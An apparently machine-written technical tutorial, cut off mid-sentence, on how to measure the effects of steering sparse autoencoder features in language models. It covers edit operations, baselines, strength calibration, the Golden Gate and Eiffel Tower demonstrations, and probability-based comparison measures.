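# Measuring how edits to sparse autoencoder features change a language model's outputs

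## What is edited and what is compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few active components, called features, out of many thousands. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a bug in computer code or flattery. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activity, so a researcher can turn it up, turn it down or remove it while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights. Researchers usually call this steering. They measure its effect on the text by comparing the edited model with the unedited model, which is the same network without the change.

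### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, define a language model as a probability distribution over whole texts, built up from these next-token probabilities:

$$p(s) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i})$$

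Here $s_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $s_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. A program turns the probabilities into text by choosing one token, appending it and running the model again, until it chooses a token that marks the end. It can take the most probable token each time, or it can sample, drawing each token at random according to the computed probabilities. With sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question even without any edit.

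Most language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a vector (a list of numbers) for each token that runs through the whole stack. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the next-token probabilities. Because later layers take their input from this sum, a vector that a researcher adds partway through the stack can influence everything computed after that point.

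### Why features and not neurons

Individual neurons are a poor choice of what to edit because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Turning that neuron up would push the model towards all four at once. A likely reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well because only a few features matter in any one text. Single entries of the residual stream are also a poor choice. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that connect to it, and get exactly the same behaviour,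 so there is no reason for a single entry to mean anything.

An SAE looks for the combinations instead. Let $x$ be the residual stream vector of one token at one layer. In the form that Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) use in *LangFIR*, the SAE computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces one number per feature, the feature's activation $f_j$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the activations. Column $j$ of $W_{dec}$ is the feature direction $d_j$, so the decoder adds up $f_j$ times $d_j$ over all the active features, plus a constant. The difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.

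Training pulls in two directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\,\|d_j\|$$

where the first term rewards faithful rebuilding and the second charges for every active feature. Other designs get sparsity differently: a TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below a learned threshold.

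In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows, with a bias of $-0.2$ each, and the decoder has no bias. For the token vector $x = (3, 1)$, the encoder computes 2.8, 0.8 and −2.8, and ReLU sets the last to zero. This gives $f = (2.8,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, with two features active and one inactive. The decoder returns $\hat{x} = (2.8,\ 0.8)$, which leaves a reconstruction error of $(0.2,\ 0.2)$.

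Real SAEs are much larger. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% in the reconstruction error. The features also did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of those the team checked in the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

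### Where the labels come from

Training produces features with numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run the SAE over a large collection of texts and look at the passages where the feature is most active. The best-known example is feature 31164353 in the 34-million-feature SAE, which Templeton and colleagues named after the Golden Gate Bridge because nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It also activates on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in other languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek. It activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

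Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model is usually given the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, called the feature label. The label is then scored by how accurately a model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. As Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) stress in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, this procedure tests only what activates a feature, not what the feature does to the output. A label can also describe the activating inputs too narrowly, and *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this concern about the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

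### Four ways to edit a feature

Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, change one activation, decode again, and add the error back unchanged. The result differs from the original only by the change to that feature, so every such edit adds some multiple of $d_j$ to $x$. The operations differ in how they set that multiple. The right-hand column below shows each operation applied to the second feature of the toy SAE, whose activation is 0.8.

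| Edit to feature $j$ | Residual stream afterwards | Toy result from $x = (3, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple $\alpha$ of its direction | $x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$ | $\alpha = 2$ gives $(3,\ 3)$ |
| Clamp it to a value $c$ | $x' = x + (c - f_j)\, d_j$ | $c = 4$ gives $(3,\ 4.2)$ |
| Scale it by a factor $s$ | $x' = x + (s - 1)\, f_j\, d_j$ | $s = 3$ gives $(3,\ 2.6)$ |
| Set it to zero | $x' = x - f_j\, d_j$ | gives $(3,\ 0.2)$ |

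The number $\alpha$, $c$ or $s$ is the steering strength. Addition moves every token by the same amount. Scaling has no effect where the feature is inactive, so it can amplify a concept already present but cannot introduce a new one. Clamping raises or lowers each token's activation to $c$. With $c = 4$, for example, an activation of 6 goes down by 2. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition so that the shift would not change sign between tokens.

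A clamp can also set a feature to a negative value, which the encoder could never produce, and this subtracts the feature's direction. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the common interpretation, that a positive clamp encourages a concept and a negative one suppresses it. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for dialogue and assistants to minus twice its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model said it was a person.

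Setting a feature to zero removes less than one might expect. In the toy case 0.2 remains along the second direction, because that part sat in the reconstruction error. Wong and colleagues use a stronger operation, directional ablation, which deletes everything along the direction regardless of where it came from:

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

with $\hat{d}$ the direction rescaled to length one. It would give $(3,\ 0)$. The price is that it also deletes what other features with overlapping directions contributed. A milder alternative to zero is the feature's average activation on the task at hand, which *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) defines as mean-ablation. The choice among these operations affects what a test can show, and so does the choice of tokens to edit.

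### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

For their first example of steering, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times $m$, the highest activation they had seen in their text collection, at every token, including those in the user's question. The clamp adds $10m\,d_j$ where the feature was inactive, which is nearly everywhere, and slightly less where the text was already about the bridge. Because the added amount is nearly constant, people sometimes describe the method as clamping and sometimes as adding a constant.

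Anthropic's summary for general readers compares two answers to a question about the model's physical form. The unedited model answered that it was an AI model and had none, and the edited model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". In May 2024 the company put the edited model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it would suggest spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog. The edited model differed from the original only in the activity of one feature, with no hidden instruction to play a bridge and no further training.

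These answers leave little doubt that the edit had an effect, but they don't show how large it was, because they are selected examples reported without counts. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on features related to social bias, called the earlier experiments qualitative and asked whether steering would also change scores on standard tests. The team sampled ten answers to each multiple-choice question and worked with the proportions.

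### The effect as a difference between distributions

Let $P_q$ be the probability distribution over texts that the unedited model produces for a prompt $q$, and let $Q_q$ be the edited model's distribution for the same prompt, with the same rule for choosing tokens. The effect of the edit on that prompt is the difference between $Q_q$ and $P_q$. An answer from either model is a single draw from that model's distribution.

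No one can list every possible text, so an evaluator usually picks a property to measure. If $g(y)$ is 1 when text $y$ mentions the bridge and 0 when it does not, the effect on that property is the difference between two averages:

$$\Delta_g(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q_q}[g(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_q}[g(y)]$$

Suppose the unedited model mentions the bridge in 10% of its answers to a question about travel, and the edited model mentions it in 30%. The true effect is 20 percentage points. If we sample one answer from each model, both answers or neither will mention the bridge in 66% of pairs, and the edit will appear to have no effect. Only the edited answer will mention it in 27% of pairs. In the other 7%, only the unedited answer will mention it, and the edit will appear to make mentions less common. An edit with no effect can also appear to work. If both models mention the bridge in 20%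 of their answers, only the edited answer will mention it in 16% of pairs.

Much of the statistical work on this comparison comes from outside SAE research. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares the responses of a base model and an altered one to the same prompts, under the same sampling rule. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) keeps the model fixed, changes the prompt, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The reasoning also applies to feature edits because it requires only the two sets of answers.

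### Intended effects, side effects and causes

The intended effect is the change in output that the researcher wanted the edit to cause. A side effect is any other change in output that the edit causes. Because this distinction depends on the researcher's aim, the researcher has to specify that aim before anyone looks at the answers. For example, the Golden Gate edit made the model falsely claim to be the bridge. This claim is a side effect if the aim was to make the model bring up the bridge, but it is the intended effect if the aim was to change how the model describes itself.

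Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use the term in much the same way for steering with learned directions in general. They found that side effects were common across 67 behaviours and three models. Duan uses the term more narrowly, for how much the direction of an edit's effect on the logits varies between contexts and for how much the edit changes other features in a later layer. Changes in other features happen inside the model and may not affect the text, so they are better as a warning of side effects than as a measurement of them.

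An evaluation has to answer three questions, and evidence for one does not settle the others. The first is whether the intended change occurred. Answering it requires a measure of the intended property and enough answers from both models, over prompts that represent the researcher's intended use. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's style of experiment on Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and got steering to work. However, the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, so a change seen on a few prompts may not appear on others.

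An edit may also change the answers in other ways, and there are too many possible changes for the evaluator to measure them all. The evaluator can choose some to measure in advance, such as accuracy on a knowledge test, but can find others only by searching the two sets of answers for differences.

With everything else held equal, a reliable difference between the two models must come from the edit, but not necessarily from the concept in the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond any value seen in ordinary text to get interesting results, and at a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. A large enough push in any direction changes the text. To separate the effect of the concept from the effect of a large push, a researcher needs a matched control, which is an edit that disturbs the model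 equally but does not use the feature under test.

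## Fixing the edit, its strength and the baseline

Two teams can edit the same feature in the same model and get different results if they choose different operations, layers, tokens to edit, strengths, baselines, prompts or rules for generating text. A researcher should fix these choices before scoring any output. Finding a suitable strength usually takes some trial and error, but the researcher can still fix the rule for choosing it in advance.

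### Adding, clamping and scaling

Addition is the simplest operation, since every edited token moves by the same vector. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy, uses it at a single layer.

Clamping a feature can raise its activation on some tokens and lower it on others. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps a group of hazard-related features to one or two times their mean activation on true positives, cases where a hazard was present and correctly detected. When the multiplier is one, the target is the mean, so some of those cases will normally start above it and the clamp will lower their hazard features, which is presumably the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

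Multiplying a feature's activation has no effect where that activation is zero. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) tried to make GPT-2, a small older model, write about medicine, finance or law in reply to everyday conversation. Their method, ContrastiveSteer, adds to each feature in proportion to how much more active it is on the target topic than on general text. They compared it with scaling, which multiplied the activations of the 320 best-matching features by six. A classifier assigned 97% of outputs to medicine with ContrastiveSteer, 7% with scaling and 6% with no edit. Medical features are probably inactive in most everyday conversation, which leaves scaling little to amplify. The two methods also weight the features differently, which may account for part of the gap.

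The evidence on adding versus clamping is mixed. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods on Google's Gemma 2 models, found clamping less effective than addition. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) found the reverse for one feature of Llama 3.1. One possible reason is that addition builds on the existing activation, so it pushes the feature higher once the model has started writing about the concept, while a clamp holds it level.

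The name of an operation is not enough to repeat it, but a formula avoids the ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues label their scaling comparison "Clamp". Ronge and colleagues also use the term clamping, but describe it as the SAE's normal output plus that output times a coefficient, which is scaling. In their appendix, the coefficient instead multiplies the feature vector, which sounds like addition. A strength of zero is also ambiguous, because it means no edit under addition but removes the feature under a clamp.

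### Layer and tokens

Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers of Llama 3.1. Edits in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and edits in late layers did little. They judged this by reading examples. Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, using a domain score that measures how similar the output is to real texts on the target topic. For medicine, the score was 0.144 without an edit, 0.377 with an edit at layer 8 and 0.144 again at layer 11. The best layer was 7 for finance and 9 for law. Reporting only the best layer for each topic makes a method look better than it is if that layer was chosen on the same prompts, so choosing the layer needs the same precautions as choosing the strength.

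Studies also differ in which tokens they edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, edit every token of the prompt and the response, including the formatting tokens that mark chat turns. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) edits only the last token of the prompt. Editing the whole prompt changes how the model represents the question as well as how it writes the answer. A researcher interested only in the writing can edit just the response tokens.

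An edit of the same strength can also disturb some tokens more than others. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that residual stream vectors had an average length of 1,577 over the prompt tokens and about 840 over the response tokens. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to one of average length would make it 18% longer in the prompt and 56% longer in the response.

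Researchers need to decide separately whether to edit the marker that opens every text. Jørgensen and Hansen include it in their edit. Ronge and colleagues found features in Llama 3.1 with huge activations on this marker, including one labelled "monetary values and financial information" that reaches 156. Clamping that feature to 10 would raise it on most words but lower it by 146 on the marker. Setting the clamp at ten times the feature's maximum would give 1,560, a value based on its activation on the marker rather than on text about money.

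### The baseline and the reconstruction error

The natural baseline is the original model. Some programs, however, pass the residual stream through the SAE and give the later layers whatever the decoder returns. If such a program clamps feature $j$ to $c$, the later layers receive

$$x'_{\text{SAE}} = \hat{x} + (c - f_j)\,d_j = x + (c - f_j)\,d_j - e$$

because $\hat{x} = x - e$. The token has changed in two ways: the feature has moved, and the reconstruction error $e$ has gone missing. Adding the error back, as Templeton and colleagues do, removes the second change:

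$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f_j)\,d_j + e = x + (c - f_j)\,d_j$$

In the toy SAE, $x = (3, 1)$ and the reconstruction error is $e = (0.2,\ 0.2)$. Clamping the second feature to 4 gives $(2.8,\ 4)$ without the error and $(3,\ 4.2)$ with it. Only the version with the error keeps the first coordinate at its original value of 3.

The omitted reconstruction error can be as large as the edit. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to an error with a typical length of up to $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$ times the activity's typical distance from its average. Louapre's best edit was about half the typical length of the residual stream. These figures come from different models and are measured slightly differently, but they are close enough that a researcher could easily blame the feature for damage that the SAE caused.

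Another solution is to use the model with the SAE inserted and no feature changed as the baseline. Both models then lack $e$, and for the same input vector they differ only by $(c - f_j)\,d_j$. However, this measures the edit's effect in a model that the SAE has already altered, and the effect in the original model may be different. It also leaves out the effect of inserting the SAE, which matters to anyone who plans to use the edited model. If $e$ has to be left out, it is better to report results for all three models. Comparing the original model with the SAE-inserted model then gives the effect of the SAE, and comparing the SAE-inserted model with the edited model gives the effect of the edit.

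Published studies differ on this point:

| Study | Path of the edit | Unedited condition or main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Through the SAE, error left out | SAE inserted, no feature changed |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Through the SAE, error added back | A model prompted to include the concept |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Vector added to the residual stream | Original model |
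| Louapre | Vector added to the residual stream | Original model, and the same model told to mention the tower |
| Ronge and colleagues | Described in two ways | Steering coefficient of zero |

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which steers vision models, keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the edit in another way. It decodes the features twice, once amplified and once unchanged, and subtracts the unchanged result from the amplified one. The SAE's constant term cancels, leaving only the change to the features.

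### Setting the strength

A raw coefficient means little without the scale of the model. At the layers they edited, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average residual stream lengths of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A coefficient of 10 is a substantial push in Llama and almost nothing in Qwen. The relative strength

$$r = \frac{|\alpha|\,\|d_j\|}{\text{average of } \|x\|}$$

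makes the numbers comparable. For a clamp, $|c - f_j|$ takes the place of $|\alpha|$. The pair's sweeps went up to 1,000, 400 and 10, which correspond to relative strengths of 0.63, 0.52 and 0.29.

The average length depends on which tokens are included. Louapre measured the same Llama model on the opening lines of *Moby-Dick* and found lengths roughly equal to the layer number. That would be about 19 at the layer where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found 35. Their prompts included the chat formatting, which may explain the difference. A coefficient of 10 is a relative strength of 0.29 if the average length is 35 and 0.53 if it is 19, so a report should specify which tokens the average includes.

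Another option is to scale the strength by the SAE's own activations. Wu and colleagues multiply each feature's maximum activation by a factor. Joshi and colleagues use the average of all nonzero activations, $\bar{z}$. They started from GPT-2, where a strength of 5 worked well and $\bar{z}$ was 1.792, and set the strength for any other model $m$ to

$$\alpha_m = \frac{5}{1.792}\,\bar{z}_m$$

In Gemma-3-1B, $\bar{z}$ is about 280 and the formula gives a strength of 792. A search found that 500 worked best, but the gain in domain score was nearly as large with the calibrated value (0.232 against 0.239). For Gemma-2-2B, the formula gave 17.6 and the search gave 30, and the gains were again almost equal. A strength of 5 had no visible effect in Gemma-3-1B. For example, when steered towards finance, the model continued a story about driving to a funeral. The calibration therefore finds roughly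 the right scale without generating any text.

Joshi and colleagues judged success by the domain score, which rises with domain vocabulary whether or not the text makes sense. In GPT-2 steered towards finance, which they class as a success, only 7.8% of the word pairs in the output were distinct, so most of the text must have been repetition. Choosing the strength with the highest domain score can therefore make the text degenerate.

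A sweep of edit strengths should include zero and several steps in each direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a Qwen feature whose label concerned disclaimers about being an AI. The unedited model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a strength of +1,000, the rate was 0%. Across the full sweep, the rate peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides, whereas a single test at +1,000 would suggest that the feature suppresses disclaimers.

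The prompts used to choose the strength should not be used to report the result. If 14 strengths are equally good and each average score has an independent random error of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.17 too high on average, by luck alone. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues use ten instructions per concept, choosing among 14 strengths on five of them and scoring the chosen strength on the other five. Jørgensen and Hansen use 20 instructions and 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, and repeatedly split the instructions into one set for choosing the strength and another for scoring it.

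### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre tried to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration on an open model, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, had one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77. Anthropic's practice of using strengths of five or ten times the maximum would have meant a strength between about 25 and 50, but almost every strength above 20 produced gibberish.

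Different prompts needed different strengths, even within the usable range. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive text at 11. When asked for business ideas, the edit had no obvious effect at strength 8, but the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

Louapre looked for the best compromise by adding the feature direction at strengths from 0 to about 14 and generating answers to 50 prompts from Alpaca Eval, a public set of about 800 instructions. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the tower, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero.

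Below a strength of 5, the edited model behaved like the unedited one. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often, but fluency and instruction following dropped sharply. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, about half the typical length of the residual stream at that layer and 1.8 times the feature's highest activation. The curve was noisy even with 50 prompts, so the exact figure is less reliable than the range.

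Louapre then tested 8.5 on 400 prompts. The edited model averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unedited model with a system prompt telling it to mention the tower every time. An answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one of the three measures.

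Louapre found that clamping the Eiffel Tower feature at 8.5 made the tower appear more often without worsening the other scores. Louapre also lowered the temperature, which makes sampling favour more probable tokens, and penalised tokens the model had already used. The text became more fluent, but the two settings were changed together, so the improvement can't be credited to either one. Steering two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once, with strengths found by an automated search, improved the results only marginally further.

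The study covers one concept in one fairly small model, and other features may have wider useful ranges. But it explains why testing a feature only once, at a strength taken from elsewhere, gives weak evidence that the feature doesn't work. At a strength of 4, this feature would have seemed to have no effect, and at 20 it would have seemed to do only damage.

### Equal strength and equal effect

Features in the same model can also need very different strengths. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) found no single best strength for its features in Gemma 2 2B, so it tried values from 30 to 300 and chose one for each feature. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature for coffee's effects on health that worked at 5, made the model answer "tea" first at 6, and began to break its grammar at 8. Other features had no effect until the strength reached 10 or more. Anthropic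 reported a useful range shared by 29 features, but their effects may still differ at the same strength within that range.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two features can make a model mention coffee with fewer side effects. At a strength of 6, feature A raises mentions by 30 percentage points and lowers accuracy on a knowledge test by 2 points. Feature B lowers accuracy by only half a point, but it also raises mentions by only 5 points. If raising mentions by 30 points with B takes a strength of 12 and lowers accuracy by 6 points, A is the better choice.

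Comparing features at equal strength shows how much each one changes the output for an edit of a given size. This is useful for studying the model, and matching the size of the edit also matters when a random direction serves as a control. To choose between features, the researcher should instead adjust the strength of each edit until they all produce the same intended effect, then compare the side effects. If a feature can't produce that effect at any strength, that is also worth reporting.

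### Prompts and decoding

The prompts determine which effects can appear. An edit meant to remove a concept needs prompts where the unedited model uses it, because a concept that never appears cannot become rarer. An edit meant to introduce a concept needs prompts where it is normally rare. Both also need unrelated prompts, to check whether the edit affects other outputs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used three prompts that invited introspection, such as asking what question fascinates the model, and three practical ones, such as asking for a tomato soup recipe. They kept the same six in every sweep, so a difference between two strengths could not come from a change of prompts. Six prompts are enough to compare strengths on those prompts but too few to show how the edit behaves in general use.

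The settings for generating text should be the same for both models, including the maximum length, because a longer answer has more chances to mention the tower. A model with a 10% chance of mentioning it in any 100 tokens will do so in about 13% of 128-token answers and 42% of 512-token answers. Wu and colleagues stopped at 128 tokens, while Louapre allowed 256 in the sweep and 512 in the final test. The longer limit may partly explain why the score for including the tower rose from about 0.75 in the sweep to 1.03 in the final test.

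Penalties on repeated tokens suppress repetition, which is one of the clearest signs that an edit is too strong. They can also discourage the model from repeating the word the edit is meant to promote. Wu and colleagues decided against a penalty because applying one often doesn't resemble normal use. Ronge and colleagues applied a frequency penalty of 1.0, with a temperature of 0.5, 70 tokens of output and a fixed random seed of 16. The fixed seed makes their examples repeatable, but it gives only one draw from each model, so measuring how much the answers vary takes several seeds.

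### One edit written out in full

The specification below adapts Louapre's basic edit and extends it with negative strengths, prompts about Paris and repeated answers. The edit adds the vector directly to the residual stream so that it doesn't discard the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the exact release and numerical precision on record |
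| Feature | Number 21576 in the layer 15 residual stream SAE listed on Neuronpedia as 15-resid-post-aa |
| Intended effect | More answers that refer to the Eiffel Tower |
| Operation | $x' = x + \alpha\,\hat{d}$ at the output of layer 15, with $\hat{d}$ the feature direction rescaled to length one |
| Tokens | Every token of the prompt and the response, including the opening marker and chat formatting |
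| Baseline | The original model with no SAE inserted |
| Strengths to try | −14 to 14 in steps of 0.5 |
| Rule for choosing | Highest average harmonic mean on 50 Alpaca Eval prompts; in a tie, the strength closest to zero |
| Relative strength | $\lvert\alpha\rvert$ divided by the average length of $x$ over the unedited model's response tokens |
| Prompts for reporting | 400 other Alpaca Eval prompts and 50 questions about Paris, towers and travel, reported separately |
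| Decoding | Temperature 1.0, no repetition penalty, at most 512 tokens, five answers per prompt with recorded seeds |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." for both models |

A second team can check its program before generating answers to score. With $\alpha = 0$ and the most probable token chosen every time, the output should match the original model's token for token. With $\alpha = 8.5$, the residual stream just after layer 15 should differ from the original by a vector of length 8.5 at every token of the prompt, apart from rounding. If the length of this difference varies from token to token, the program is probably clamping or scaling the feature, or failing to add back the reconstruction error.

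## Comparing token probabilities and matched samples

The most direct way to compare the edited and original models is to look at their next-token probabilities. These contain no sampling noise and can reveal a change that would not show up in a few sampled answers.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example from another kind of steering, which adds a direction computed from contrasting prompts. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-sighted choices, offered it a new car now or a better one in a year, and started its answer with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model gave "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 0.39, and put another 0.16 on "shorter" and "short". In the unsteered model, "immediate", "shorter" and "short" were not among the ten most probable words. The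 steered model's sampled answer continued with "latter option", which made the steering look like a failure, but another draw could easily have made it look like a success.

### Three measures of a changed distribution

Suppose a model has three possible next tokens, A, B and C. Their probabilities are $p = (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$ before the edit and $p' = (0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.4)$ after it.

The logit difference compares two tokens that the researcher picks in advance. A single logit means little, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting one logit from another removes this ambiguity and gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

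$$\ell_C - \ell_A = \ln\frac{p_C}{p_A}$$

In this example, the log odds of C against A rise from −1.79 to 0.29. This increase of 2.08 means the edit multiplied the odds by eight. The measure works well when the intended effect involves two clear alternatives. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest tracking the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" when replacing some of a model's activations as it completes a sentence about where a landmark is.

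The logit difference between A and B leaves out every other token. If the edit changed the probabilities to (0.1, 0.05, 0.85), the logit difference would stay the same, although the model would now choose C 85% of the time. The logit difference can also change a lot when the text hardly changes. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires a logit increase of 9.22. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) raises another problem, which is that a change in logit difference can be positive or negative. Opposite changes on different prompts can therefore cancel in an average.

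Total variation covers the whole vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, p') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p'_v - p_v|$$

Total variation is the total probability that the edit has moved from some tokens to others, which is 0.30 in this example. An edit with a total variation of 0.30 cannot change the probability of any group of tokens by more than 30 percentage points. But total variation is insensitive to large relative changes in the probabilities of rare tokens. If an edit raises only one token's probability, from one in a million to 1%, the total variation is about 0.01, although the token is 10,000 times more likely.

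The KL divergence of the edited from the unedited distribution is more sensitive to such a change:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_v p'_v \ln\frac{p'_v}{p_v}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(edited probability / unedited probability) over tokens, weighted by the edited model's probabilities. It is 0.35 nats (natural-logarithm units) in the example and 0.08 nats for the rare token. Swapping the two distributions changes these values to 0.28 and 0.01, so a report has to specify the direction. The divergence is infinite if a token has zero probability in the unedited model but not in the edited one. This can happen when the decoding rule cuts off improbable tokens, so it is safer to compute the divergence from the full distributions.

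*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses the KL divergence between the outputs before and after steering to limit the steering strength. KL divergence could also put edits to different features on a common scale. But neither total variation nor KL divergence depends on what the tokens mean, so replacing "large" with "big" can move as much probability as replacing "safe" with "unsafe".

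The choice of measure can also change a conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested which parts of GPT-2 XL matter for recalling facts. In one version of the test, a ratio expressing the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 with probability as the measure and 1.22 with logit difference. A sensible compromise is to report logit difference for the intended effect and total variation distance or KL divergence for the overall size of the change.

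### Fixed text and free writing

Next-token probabilities depend on the preceding text, which can be supplied in two ways. One is teacher forcing, which means running both models over the same fixed text and comparing their probabilities at each position. Both models always receive the same preceding words, so an earlier change in wording cannot affect the comparison.

Duan added one SAE feature direction at a time at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages and compared the logits with and without the edit. Duan also used these runs to measure how later features changed and how stable the logit effects were across contexts. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) used teacher forcing to track the effects of a brief edit through the later layers. If the edit covers every token, the difference at one position also includes the effects of edits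 at earlier positions, because later layers can use information from those positions.

Token probabilities measured on a fixed text show the effect of an edit only for similar texts. If the fixed text is an answer from the unedited model, the measurement misses how the edited model's own first mention of the Eiffel Tower would affect what it writes next. The result also depends on the format of the prompt. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards accepting changes to itself and asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone. It selected the answer authorising the change when the prompt listed the two possible answers, but when they were left out, it wrote that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

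To get closer to ordinary use, they took open-ended prompts from an earlier steering study and paired each with two continuations generated by GPT-4, one showing the target behaviour and one opposing it. They then measured how likely each continuation was with and without steering. Successful steering should make the first more likely and the second less likely. Steering towards short-sightedness made both less likely on average, which a researcher who scored only the opposing continuations would have counted as a success.

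The other way is to let each model write freely. Once the two texts differ, each model is continuing a different text, so this comparison includes the effect of each changed word on what follows. That effect can be large even when the edit does little at each token. For example, suppose the total variation distance between the models' next-token distributions is 0.02 at every position. Even if the sampling uses fresh random numbers at each position to make the models' choices match as often as possible, the texts will stay identical for 100 tokens only 13% of the time.

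The two methods come together in the KL divergence between whole texts. For one prompt, with $Q$ and $P$ again the edited and unedited models' distributions over texts,

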